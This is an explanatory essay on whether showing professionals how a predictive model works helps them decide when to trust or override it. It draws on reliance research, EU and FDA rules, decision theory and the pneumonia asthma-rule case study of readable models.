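# Whether seeing how a model works helps people decide when to trust or override it

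## The choice to follow or override a model, and what transparency can show

Many professionals now see a predictive model's output when they make decisions. The model is software that estimates something about a case, such as the chance that a patient will die or that a child will come to harm, but the doctor or social worker remains responsible for the decision. For example, an emergency doctor has to choose between admitting a 70-year-old man with pneumonia and sending him home with antibiotics. Her screen shows a 2 percent risk of death within 30 days, the label "low risk" and a recommendation to treat him at home, but he looks sicker than that to her. She can follow the recommendation or override it by deciding differently. Advocates of transparency argue that she will choose better if she can see how the model arrived at 2 percent.

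### From a patient's record to a recommendation

The man's age, breathing rate and blood results are features, the individual inputs a model uses. The developers ran a program on training data, which here means the records of past pneumonia patients and their outcomes. The program searched for a calculation linking the features to the outcome. Applying that calculation to the man's features gives the score of 2 percent.

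A model can fit its training data well by using a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in that data for a reason that will not hold in use. For example, one well-known pneumonia model relied on the low death rate of patients with asthma, which reflected the intensive care they had received.

To turn a score into a recommendation, someone has to choose a cut-off, which involves judging how much each outcome matters. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) give the example of a doctor considering a biopsy. They assign a value of 1 to a biopsy that finds disease, 0 to a biopsy on a healthy patient, and a value in between, written ε, to no biopsy. The expected value of the biopsy is therefore the probability of disease, so the doctor should go ahead whenever that probability exceeds ε. A patient with a 40 percent chance of disease would not have a biopsy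 if ε were 0.5, the figure they use for demonstration, but would have one if ε were 0.1. The emergency doctor might likewise accept the 2 percent figure but reject the advice, because she gives more weight to a death at home than the people who chose the cut-off did.

### What transparency can put on the screen

Transparency means giving the decision-maker information about how a model reached its output, beyond the output itself. That covers some very different displays.

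A readable model is one whose complete calculation a person can inspect. It might be a scorecard that gives two points for age over 65, three for low oxygen and two for confusion, with a table that converts the total into a risk. Or it might be a set of curves, one per feature, whose heights the computer adds together. A doctor with the scorecard can redo the sum, work out what score a different patient would get, and notice that kidney disease, for example, isn't on it.

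She can do none of this with a black-box model, because its owner keeps the calculation hidden or because the calculation is too complex to follow. She can instead get an after-the-fact explanation of the output, produced by a separate method or by the model itself. Guo and colleagues generated four kinds for a medical model built on radiology data. Two of them, LIME and SHAP, score each feature by its contribution to a single output. LIME fits a simple model to the black box's outputs on altered copies of the case; SHAP divides the difference between this output and the average output among the features. For an image, such scores usually appear as a heat map. The other two kinds retrieve the most similar patient with either the same predicted label or a different label.

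Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what determined the model's output. It is hardly a concern with a readable model, because the user sees the calculation itself. An after-the-fact explanation can be unfaithful, and the doctor usually couldn't tell this from her screen.

A language model's written rationale has the same weakness, although it reads like a note from a colleague. A doctor who asks one whether to admit the man may get a paragraph citing his stable blood pressure and clear thinking. She can check both statements against the chart, and they may be sound medical reasons. But the paragraph comes from the same black box, and even if every sentence is correct, it may not report what led the model to its answer.

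Other displays don't explain the individual output. A confidence figure of 90 percent should mean that the model is right in about 90 of every 100 cases with that figure, so a doctor can use it to judge how often to expect an error, but not what causes it. Documentation of the training data shows whose records the developers used. If very few of those patients were over 65, the doctor has reason to doubt the model's output for a 70-year-old man.

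A bare list of the model's features may be useful, even though it seems the least informative display, because it can help the decision-maker identify her private information, meaning the relevant facts that she has and the model does not. In their mathematics, Guo and colleagues separate the features a model receives from the additional ones only the human has, and they give the example of a clinician who can observe the patient directly. Suppose the man lives alone and has not eaten for two days. If the list contains neither fact, the doctor has a reason to depart from the score. But if the list includes his age, she would be counting it twice if she raised her estimate because he is 70.

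### Four outcomes, and a hundred cases

Whatever the doctor sees, her choice ends in one of four ways.

| | The model is right | The model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She follows it | Right decision | Overreliance |
| She overrides it | Underreliance | Corrective override |

Appropriate reliance means following a model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following the model when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Overriding a model when it is wrong is called a corrective override. A clinician at the bedside has to decide whether to follow the model without knowing whether it is right.

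The number of model errors caught is a misleading measure of a doctor or a display because it ignores correct outputs that were overridden. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Since there are only two possible answers, overriding any of the 20 errors produces the right answer, while overriding any of the 80 correct outputs produces a wrong one.

| | Errors overridden (of 20) | Correct outputs overridden (of 80) | Right decisions (of 100) |
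|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Doctor A | 8 | 5 | 83 |
| Doctor B | 14 | 20 | 74 |

Doctor B corrects 14 of the model's errors, compared with Doctor A's 8, but also overrides 20 correct recommendations, compared with A's 5. Someone who always followed the model would make 80 correct decisions. Doctor A makes 83 (80 + 8 − 5), and Doctor B makes only 74 (80 + 14 − 20), which is worse than always following the model.

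The same calculation works for any model. Let *p* be the share of cases the model gets right, *h* the share of its errors that a person overrides and *f* the share of its correct outputs that she overrides. Her share of correct decisions is *p* + (1 − *p*)*h* − *pf*, and her overrides raise that share above *p* only if *h*/*f* is larger than *p*/(1 − *p*). For a model that is right 80 percent of the time, that threshold is 4. Doctor A overrides 40 percent of the errors and 6.25 percent of the correct outputs, a ratio of 6.4, which is above the threshold. Doctor B's rates are 70 and 25 percent, and her ratio of 2.8 is below it.

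The threshold rises steeply as models become more accurate. At 95 percent accuracy it is 19, and Doctor A, with the same skill as before, would reduce the number of right decisions from 95 to about 91. So an experiment in which people improved on a weak model does not show that they would improve on a strong one.

This arithmetic treats all mistakes as equally bad. Doctor B catches 6 more errors than Doctor A but also makes 15 more mistaken overrides. If each of those 6 errors would have sent home a patient who then died, and each of the 15 overrides meant an unnecessary night in hospital, most people would prefer Doctor B. The two doctors would do equally well if a missed error were two and a half times as bad as a mistaken override.

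Two human tendencies can push these numbers in opposite directions. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it leads to overreliance. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs better than the available alternative, and it leads to underreliance. Experimenters have observed this aversion in people who had just watched an algorithm make a mistake. Overreliance is an outcome and can occur without automation bias, as when a doctor checks carefully but is still wrong to follow the model.

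### Trust and reliance

Researchers often ask people how far they trust a model, but the answers may not predict what people do. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour that an observer can record. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes how the two can differ. A person may trust a system highly because its advice tends to agree with her, without ever having assessed it. She may also distrust a system but have to rely on it, as a doctor might when hospital policy leaves her little choice. And if the system is very accurate, someone who accepts all its advice will get good results. Appropriate reliance requires telling good advice from bad, which none of these people is doing.

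Reliance is also hard to measure. If the emergency doctor had already decided to send the man home, her agreement with the model doesn't show that she relied on it. To deal with this, experimenters have participants decide alone, then show them the advice and let them decide again. From 729 search results covering 2018 to the end of 2025, Raees and Papangelis kept 22 peer-reviewed studies that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics, and 20 of them used this kind of sequence. They excluded, among others, studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of decision. The example of Doctors A and B suggests why, since a rate of agreement cannot distinguish a good override from a bad one.

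Twenty of the 22 studies recruited novices and only two recruited people with expertise in the domain or in AI, which matters especially to anyone interested in doctors or judges. In seven of the studies, the "AI" was simulated.

### The four claims

The usual case for transparency consists of four claims about what a person can do once she sees how a result came about.

1. She can catch results that contradict her intuition, such as a risk that falls when it ought to rise.
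2. She can find errors in the data, such as a blood pressure that somebody typed into the wrong field.
3. She can correct her own selective perception, which means noticing or weighting mainly the evidence that is striking or fits what one already expects.
4. She will be readier to accept the model when it deserves it.

Catching strange results and finding data errors would both show up as corrective overrides, but neither happens automatically. A result that contradicts intuition may come from a shortcut the model has learned, or it may reflect something true that the doctor did not know, so a display that makes every surprise visible could easily turn a Doctor A into a Doctor B. Transparency is more likely to help with data errors, because the doctor can check the displayed value against the patient.

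The claim about selective perception concerns errors in her own judgement, not the model's. She may have focused on the man's grey face and paid little attention to his normal oxygen level and steady breathing. A display that shows her those signs could stop her from overriding a correct score. It could also do harm if it draws her attention to the features the model used and away from information that only she has.

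Acceptance differs from the other measures because more of it is only sometimes good. If a display persuaded both doctors to follow every output, Doctor B would make six more right decisions and Doctor A would make three fewer. An experiment in which an explanation made people more willing to use a model has therefore not yet shown that the explanation helped them, because the claim is mainly about whether people trust the model when it deserves it.

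### What the law takes for granted

Legislators have acted without waiting for the evidence. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used in areas listed in Annex III, such as employment, law enforcement and the administration of justice. Others are high-risk because they fall under the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as the law on medical devices.

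*Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act as consolidated in July 2026, mainly requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to make them transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. Providers must describe the input or training data only "when appropriate", and the system's capacity to explain its output only "where applicable". The article does not require a readable model, so a provider could apparently comply with a black box and good documentation.

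The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires providers, as appropriate and proportionate, to supply a system in a way that lets the people overseeing it detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article defines as a tendency to rely or over-rely on output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) paraphrases this as "overtrust", which is an attitude rather than a behaviour. The awareness requirement is modest, since people can know about a bias and still not resist it. The article goes further only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where it requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Even there, it allows exceptions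 in areas such as policing and border control.

Articles 13 and 14 therefore depend on the claims about strange results and data errors. They do not address the overseer's selective perception. The purpose of the Act as a whole covers acceptance, since it includes promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the areas in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, citing delays in preparing technical standards among its reasons. Systems already on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

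In the United States, a similar idea helps decide whether some medical software counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded decision-support software from the definition of a device, and so from device regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace, it must work from medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional. The fourth criterion, the relevant one here, requires the software to be intended to let that professional independently review the basis of the recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

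The FDA has changed how it interprets these criteria. Its 2022 guidance drew criticism, which Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) describes. The current final version is the FDA's nonbinding *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It is dated 29 January 2026 and replaces a version issued on 6 January, according to a transcript by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

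For the criterion on independent review, FDA recommends that developers name the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and describe the data well enough for a doctor to judge whether it represents her own patients. It also recommends that the output flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values, which applies the claim about data errors to software design. As in Europe, developers do not have to disclose the calculation itself. FDA expects adequate background information even if the software is complex or proprietary, and it accepts machine learning as a method. To help the doctor use this information, FDA also advises developers to prioritize what is most relevant to the decision and avoid overloading her, and it notes that some developers may need to do usability testing.

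Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails FDA's criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything, and FDA notes that automation bias increases in urgent situations. For example, FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it remains a device under FDA oversight. The emergency doctor's pneumonia score falls between these two examples, because it predicts over 30 days but the doctor must decide this afternoon. If the software also analyzed the man's chest X-ray, it would clearly be a device.

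An American developer can argue that its software should be exempt from medical device regulation partly because doctors can check the basis of its recommendations. Under the EU's AI Act, human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's report on the European Commission's draft classification guidelines. The Act requires high-risk systems to provide effective human oversight.

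## Theory: when an explanation can improve a decision

Suppose the emergency doctor has to answer yes or no, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. She should override the model if, given everything she knows, it is more likely to be wrong than right. An explanation can therefore improve her decision only if it moves her estimate of the chance that the model is wrong across 50 percent. If it raises that estimate from 5 percent to 30 percent, she should still follow the model.

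When one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the decision to override a model should depend on the harm from each as well as the chance of error. Let *q* be the chance that the model is wrong, *m* the harm from following a wrong output and *n* the harm from overriding a correct one. The expected harm is *qm* from following the model and (1 − *q*)*n* from overriding it, so the user should override when *q* is larger than *n*/(*m* + *n*). For example, if wrongly sending a patient home is four times as bad as wrongly admitting one, a doctor should override "send home" whenever the chance of an error is above 20 percent, but override "admit" only when it is above 80 percent.

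### How good a warning sign has to be

An explanation often works as a warning sign, as when a heat map highlights a corner of the X-ray where there is no lung, or a written rationale cites a symptom the patient doesn't have. A model might make 100 errors in 1,000 cases, with a warning sign appearing in 60 of those errors. Whether the doctor should act on the sign depends on how often it also appears in the 900 cases the model gets right.

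| | Sign in 5% of correct outputs | Sign in 10% of correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with the sign | 60 | 60 |
| Correct outputs with the sign | 45 | 90 |
| Chance of an error, given the sign | 57% | 40% |
| Right decisions if she always follows | 900 | 900 |
| Right decisions if she overrides at every sign | 915 | 870 |

If a missed error and a mistaken override are equally bad, she should override in the first case and follow the model in the second, although the sign appears in equally many errors in both cases. Overriding is then better only when the false-alarm rate is below about 6.7 percent. Here too, the advice can reverse if one mistake is worse than the other. In the second case, where the model has a 40 percent chance of being wrong, she should override if a missed error is more than one and a half times as bad as a mistaken override.

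In practice the false-alarm rate is hard to learn. A doctor who reviews the model's mistakes will find that most came with an odd heat map. To learn how often the heat map looks odd when the model is right, she would also have to review the cases that went well, and she has little reason to do that.

The 50 percent rule also depends on there being only two possible answers. When there are more, rejecting a wrong answer doesn't reveal the right one. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two hypothetical people sorting images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time. Its explanations let both of them tell perfectly when it is right. Avery's accuracy rises from 80 percent alone to 82 percent with the AI, and Blake's rises from 50 percent to 55. They use the AI equally well, and the gap between them comes from how accurate each is on their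 own after rejecting its answer. A doctor choosing among ten diagnoses should therefore compare the chance that the model is right with the chance that her own best alternative is.

Following the rule will still produce mistakes, since 43 percent of the overrides in the first column are wrong. For this reason, Fok and Weld object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which grades each decision by its outcome. Two loan applicants may have identical files and receive the same prediction, and then one repays and the other defaults. A loan officer who followed the model both times relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once under that definition, although she could not tell the cases apart. Fok and Weld would instead grade her strategy by whether she relied on whichever she could expect to do better, herself or the model.

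### Facts the model never had

The clearest reason to override a model is a decisive fact that it lacks. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in 1954. An equation gives a professor a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema tonight, but then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Nobody would stick with the equation, however good its record, because it has no input for broken legs. Meehl generally favoured formulas over clinical judgement, and his example sets a high standard for exceptions. The fracture is certain and would obviously keep the professor at home, whereas an impression that he looks unwell is much less certain and much less clearly a reason to stay in.

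People who have private information may also use it badly. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) cites evidence that many bail judges do worse when they override algorithmic recommendations.

Counting a fact twice, as the doctor might with the man's age, can reverse a decision. Suppose 10 percent of patients like the doctor's have a dangerous infection, and a high lactate level in the blood is four times as common in infected patients as in uninfected ones. A high lactate then raises the odds of infection from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31 percent. A model that used the lactate result reports 31 percent and classifies the patient as probably not infected. The doctor sees the same result on the chart and raises the odds fourfold again, to 16:9. She now believes the probability is 64 percent and overrides the model, even though its estimate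 was sound.

If the model had reached 31 percent on unrelated grounds, without the lactate result, 64 percent would have been correct. The chart looks the same in both situations, but the model's list of features shows whether it received the lactate result. Guo and Spiess point to work by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in which showing people the model's features made them weight its advice less naively.

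Often, though, the overlap is partial. A model may not take "lives alone" as an input but still use the number of earlier emergency visits, which could be higher among people who live alone. A doctor who sees the feature list might think that living alone is new information, even though the score already partly reflects it.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse how such overlap affects decisions. They treat the effect of a model's advice as the gain it would bring to a person who combined it perfectly with what she already knew, minus a penalty for combining it badly. The advice makes her decisions worse whenever the penalty is larger than the gain. Their imperfect user has one specific fault, correlation neglect, which means she treats the model's advice as independent of her own evidence even when both draw on the same facts.

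The result depends on how much of the model's information overlaps with what the user already knows. When the overlap is low, she gains from the advice even though she weighs it wrongly. When it is intermediate, a weak model makes her decisions worse and only a sufficiently strong one improves them. When it is high, using advice is never the best option, and she should decide alone until the model is good enough to decide without her. A better model does not remove the problem, because the overlap stays roughly constant as long as the model draws on the same pool of sources. In all three cases, a model that keeps improving eventually does better alone than with her, unless she learns to use it better. Amin and colleagues deduced these results from a mathematical model and did not test them on doctors. The results do show that informative advice can harm a user, which could not happen if she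 reasoned perfectly and gave it the right weight.

One possible remedy is to leave out the score. Guo and Spiess study an algorithm that reads the whole file and highlights a few facts for the decision-maker, without making a recommendation. She can then combine those facts with her own without having to guess whether a score already accounts for any of them. She can also easily check each highlighted fact against the file.

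But a selection of facts can mislead even if every fact in it is true. Guo and Spiess call readers "naive" if they take the highlighted facts at face value, and "sophisticated" if they also draw conclusions from the algorithm's choice of what to highlight. There is no limit to how badly a selection designed for sophisticated readers can serve naive ones. Showing more facts doesn't always help either. For instance, a normal temperature is misleading if the doctor doesn't also see that the patient took paracetamol an hour ago. In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul, ten facts chosen separately for each home led to better estimates than all 43 available facts. Guo and Spiess simulated the readers too, so this result illustrates the theory but doesn't show how people would respond.

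### What is left for an explanation to add

Most after-the-fact explanations contain no private information at all, since software computes them from the patient's record and the model's output. Guo and colleagues prove that such an explanation is worthless to an ideal reasoner. She has the record and the output, knows how every combination of them relates to the patient's true condition, and always picks the action with the best expected result. Write *R*(…) for her average score with the information in the brackets, *X* for the record, *Y* for the model's output and *Z* for the explanation. Then

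*R*(*X*, *Y*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Y*).

The proof relies on *Z* being a fixed function of *X* and *Y*. The ideal reasoner could work out *Z* herself, so receiving it cannot change what she believes. If the record includes everything the model used, the model's output is redundant for the same reason, and *R*(*X*, *Y*) equals *R*(*X*). Information that is redundant in this sense can still be useful to most people, as the total on a long bill is.

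Anyone who expects an explanation to help is therefore assuming that the user falls short of the ideal. Guo and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. A doctor may get only a rough impression from a long record, and a short list of important features might help her make a better estimate with less effort. Or she may judge the probabilities well but choose erratically because she is short of time, and an explanation could help her estimate whether this output is right and how much weight to give it. Someone who has no idea how the features, the output and the illness are related gains nothing from a list of important features. She needs direct information about the answer, such as the probability that the model is right.

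To measure how much room there is for improvement, they define three values.

| | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical value | *R*(*X*) − *R*(nothing) | The gain from using the record perfectly, compared with knowing only how common each outcome is |
| Potential value | *R*(*X*) − *R*(*H*) | The part of the information in the record that people's own decisions, *H*, do not already capture |
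| Behavioural value | *B* − *B*₀ | The measured change in people's average score when they receive the explanation |

The theoretical value is the same for every explanation, because it depends only on the decision problem. If it is small, even a perfect explanation could help only a little. In Guo and colleagues' biopsy example, it was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without the record, and the potential value was about as large. The estimate of potential value is weaker evidence, because the "human decisions" came from a rule they applied to radiologists' reports. None of the four explanations they generated contained much of this value itself, so any large benefit would have to come from helping the doctor use the record better.

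They then reanalysed two published experiments with crowd workers. In the first, by Lai and Tan (2019), participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with help from a simple model that gives each word a weight. In the second, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative, with help from RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The table shows how much the explanation changed accuracy, in percentage points.

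| Task | Explanation | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Heat map of influential words | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Heat map of random words | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Book reviews | Four kinds | 0 to +1 | −1 to 2 across all four |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds | −2 to 0 | −3 to 1 across all four |

The potential value partly explains the contrast. People are poor at spotting fake reviews, and their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value, so an explanation could add a lot. On book and beer reviews, nearly all the explanations contained almost no information beyond what people's decisions already reflected. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the disappointing result, and they recommend running a pilot without explanations before a full study.

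The random heat map's result is harder to explain. Randomly chosen words give no information about how the model works, yet accuracy rose by 7 points, and the interval largely overlaps with the one for the real heat map. Fok and Weld, discussing this experiment and others in which the model was much more accurate than the people, plausibly suggest that the explanations may have persuaded participants to follow the model. That would raise accuracy without making anyone better at telling the model's errors from its correct outputs, so the 10-point gain with the real heat map is poor evidence that people used the information it showed.

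### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

Fok and Weld think that how much an explanation helps people outperform both the model and their own unaided work usually depends on how much easier it makes the model's answer to verify. Their main example is a maze in which someone has to say whether any path leads to the exit. Without an explanation, she can either trust the AI's "yes" or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can trace it in seconds and needs to solve the maze only if the path runs into a wall.

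Whether a model's output is worth checking depends partly on how long the check takes. If a model errs in 10 percent of cases and each missed error takes an hour to repair, a check that catches every error saves at most six minutes per case on average. An explanation that cuts the check from ten minutes to two would make it worth doing.

The same type of display can help users check an AI's answer in one task but not in another. Fok and Weld compare two tasks in which the AI highlights text. When asked where Albert Einstein was born, it answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that says so, which confirms the answer. When asked whether a film review is positive, it answers "positive" and highlights the praise for the special effects, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. The user can find this out only by reading the whole review, which the AI was supposed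 to spare her.

Fok and Weld's survey of experiments up to 2023 fits the argument closely. It has 29 entries, each an experiment on one task. They judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of them, including maze solving and trivia questions, and in all five the person with the AI did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the combination failed to beat the better of the two. It succeeded in the remaining three, but it also succeeded when people saw only the AI's recommendations and confidence scores. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, and the five successes also involved tasks with definite answers.

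In most professional decisions, an explanation doesn't let people verify the model's answer. It might show that low oxygen contributed most to a patient's pneumonia risk score. The doctor can check the oxygen reading, but not whether the patient will be alive in 30 days. Similarly, a judge can't check whether a defendant will offend again, because that depends partly on events that haven't happened yet.

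She can look for a bad reason, but Fok and Weld explain why that often fails. The model may be wrong for a reason that sounds sensible, as with the film review, and then the explanation gives her no warning. Or the model may be right although its stated reason is bad. She may then reject a correct answer, and even if she doesn't, she has to work out the case from the beginning and saves no time. Verification can also be one-sided. If a drawn path crosses a wall, the AI's explanation is faulty, but the maze may still have another way out.

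They add that an explanation can be useful for a single decision even if it isn't faithful, meaning that it doesn't show how the AI actually reached its answer. For example, if an AI marks a path through a maze and the path leads to the exit, it makes no difference how the AI found it.

Guo and colleagues reject verifiability as a general requirement. They argue that it matches usefulness only if the explanation directly reveals the true answer, and that it ignores possible correlations among explanations, predictions and features. The warning sign in the table above supports their view. The doctor should override when she sees it, even though it doesn't verify that the output is wrong, since 43 percent of the outputs that carry it are correct. An explanation that allowed complete verification would be an extreme case of such a sign, appearing in every error and in no correct output. Fok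 and Weld describe verifiability as a spectrum, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Their dispute is mainly about whether real explanations often provide a good sign without making the answer easy to check, and the 24 entries suggest that they seldom do.

### When the fault lies in the model's rule

Both arguments take the model as fixed and consider one case at a time. But the pneumonia model's general rule that asthma is a sign of low risk was wrong, so the model would have kept underestimating the danger to asthma patients for as long as a hospital used it.

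The proof that explanations are redundant does not apply to a user who doesn't know the model's rule. Two models could both give the same man a 2 percent risk, one because his oxygen is good and the other because he has asthma. The user cannot tell from his record and the score which model she has, but a faithful explanation would show her. In their auditing example, Guo and colleagues therefore treat the model itself as the unknown, and the auditor has to identify the bias in its training data.

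They also ran a small test of this kind. They trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. The task was to read a text and its continuation and say which model had written the continuation. The explanation described up to five patterns in the model's internal activity. Three patterns provided nearly all the useful information, whereas the explanations in the biopsy example had contained little of it. With five patterns, accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (95% interval 3 to 5), and with one it did not rise. But another language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for human auditors, so we don't know how much people would gain.

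Fok and Weld leave debugging and auditing out of their argument, and suggest that explanations may suit those tasks better than single decisions. Their own idea helps explain why. Nobody can check in advance whether a patient will survive the month, but a doctor can compare the rule "asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia" with what she knows about lung disease, and a hospital can look up how its staff treated pneumonia patients with asthma.

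A day of checking is also easier to justify for a rule that affects thousands of patients than for a single prediction. A reviewer can therefore tolerate false alarms that would be harmful at the bedside. Suppose she inspects 50 curves, two of which are wrong, and marks both as suspicious along with five sound ones. Only 29 percent of the marked curves are wrong. If a single yes-or-no output had that chance of being wrong, a doctor should follow the model, assuming that wrongly overriding it is as harmful as wrongly following it. The reviewer can investigate all seven curves before she changes anything.

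If the hospital cannot repair the model right away, its doctors can still use what she finds by treating asthma as a warning sign. A doctor who knows that the model is usually wrong when it calls an asthma patient "low risk" should override that output, and can do so without an explanation of the individual score.

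## Readable models that exposed wrong rules and data errors

The rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia comes from a real project in the 1990s, in which researchers from several institutions wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Home treatment costs less than a hospital stay and is usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods of building a model for this purpose from the records of 14,199 patients. One was a neural network, which passes the features through layers of weighted sums. It had about 600 weights, and Cooper and colleagues noted that it was hard to see what such a network had learned or to add medical knowledge to it. Another was a rule learner, which searches the data for rules such as "if blood pressure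 is very low, predict death".

### The asthma rule

A rule learner in the project produced the asthma rule, which linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team asked its doctors about the rule at the next meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, but they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and may seek help sooner, and hospitals probably admitted them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. This care could have lowered their death rate below that of other patients.

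The rule accurately described past patients, but using it to decide whom to admit would be dangerous because asthma patients sent home would lose the care that had kept their risk low.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains how the rule affected the choice of model. The neural networks were the most accurate models, and the team inferred that the networks had learned the same pattern. The team could have addressed this by removing the asthma feature or retraining the networks without asthma patients, but it worried more about faults that nobody had thought of. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive care, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team therefore withheld the networks and chose logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a single weight and adds up the results.

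Logistic regression had also learned the dangerous asthma rule, but because the model was readable, the team could see the negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

The case is good evidence that inspecting a model can reveal a fault that high accuracy hides, though some of the details are less certain. Caruana's 2017 account presents the explanation as the doctors' judgement of the probable cause, while the 2015 paper states it as fact. The claim about the neural networks was also an inference. The team could have tested it by having a network score the same patients twice, once with asthma marked "yes" and once with "no", but they would have known to test asthma only because of the rule.

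Withholding the neural networks meant giving up some accuracy, and how much depended on the data. For the 14,199 patients, the loss was small. Cooper and colleagues counted the deaths among patients each model predicted would survive, and the eight models' error rates were all within 1 percent of one another. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used the project's second dataset, of 2,287 patients, to predict death and severe complications. A neural network did best of the 11 models tested on that dataset. Caruana and colleagues put its AUC at 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome than to one who did not, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. A gap of 0.09 is large enough that withholding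 the network could itself have harmed some patients.

### How a sum of curves makes a prediction

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a type of model meant to avoid this trade-off. This was a generalized additive model, the sum of separate curves mentioned earlier. Their version also includes some terms for pairs of features, because two features can matter in combination. Its formula is

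*g*(*E*[*y*]) = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

Here *E*[*y*] is the predicted probability of death and *β*₀ is a baseline that applies to everyone. Each *f*ⱼ is the curve for one feature, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of features, which a reviewer can view as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case with no pairs and a straight line for every feature. A straight line would give each degree of temperature the same effect, whereas the fitted curve is low from 36 to 40°C and very high above 40.5°C.

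The function *g* converts a probability *p* into log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The curves add up on this scale, and the total always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to the log odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

A baseline risk of 10 percent, for example, means odds of 1:9 and log odds of −2.20. In the pneumonia model, being 86 years old adds about 0.35 to the log odds, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If a patient's other terms add up to zero, the total is −2.20 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, which is a risk of 30 percent. A doctor can see how much age and fever each contributed to the increase.

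The model used 46 features. A training program built the curves from many small decision trees. It also ranked the 1,035 possible pairs of features and kept ten, which brought the model to 56 terms. Caruana and colleagues repeated the fitting 100 times on resampled data to see how much each curve varied. They also applied the method to a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. The table gives the AUC of each type of model on patients left out of its training data.

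| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (black box) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (black box) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Single curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Single curves and pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The readable model with pairs came first on pneumonia and practically tied for first on readmission. On pneumonia, less than 0.02 separated the best and worst scores, so the result is stronger evidence that the readable model is no worse than the black boxes than that it is better. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, so they were roughly level with the new model. These results all concern tables of named features. In an image the inputs are pixels, and a curve for a single pixel would mean nothing to a doctor.

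### Removing or redrawing a term

The new model also contained the asthma pattern. An expert can repair the model by deleting the asthma term, which sets its contribution to zero for everyone, or by redrawing the term so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The modellers shift each term to average zero across the training patients, so deleting one does not introduce a general bias into the predictions.

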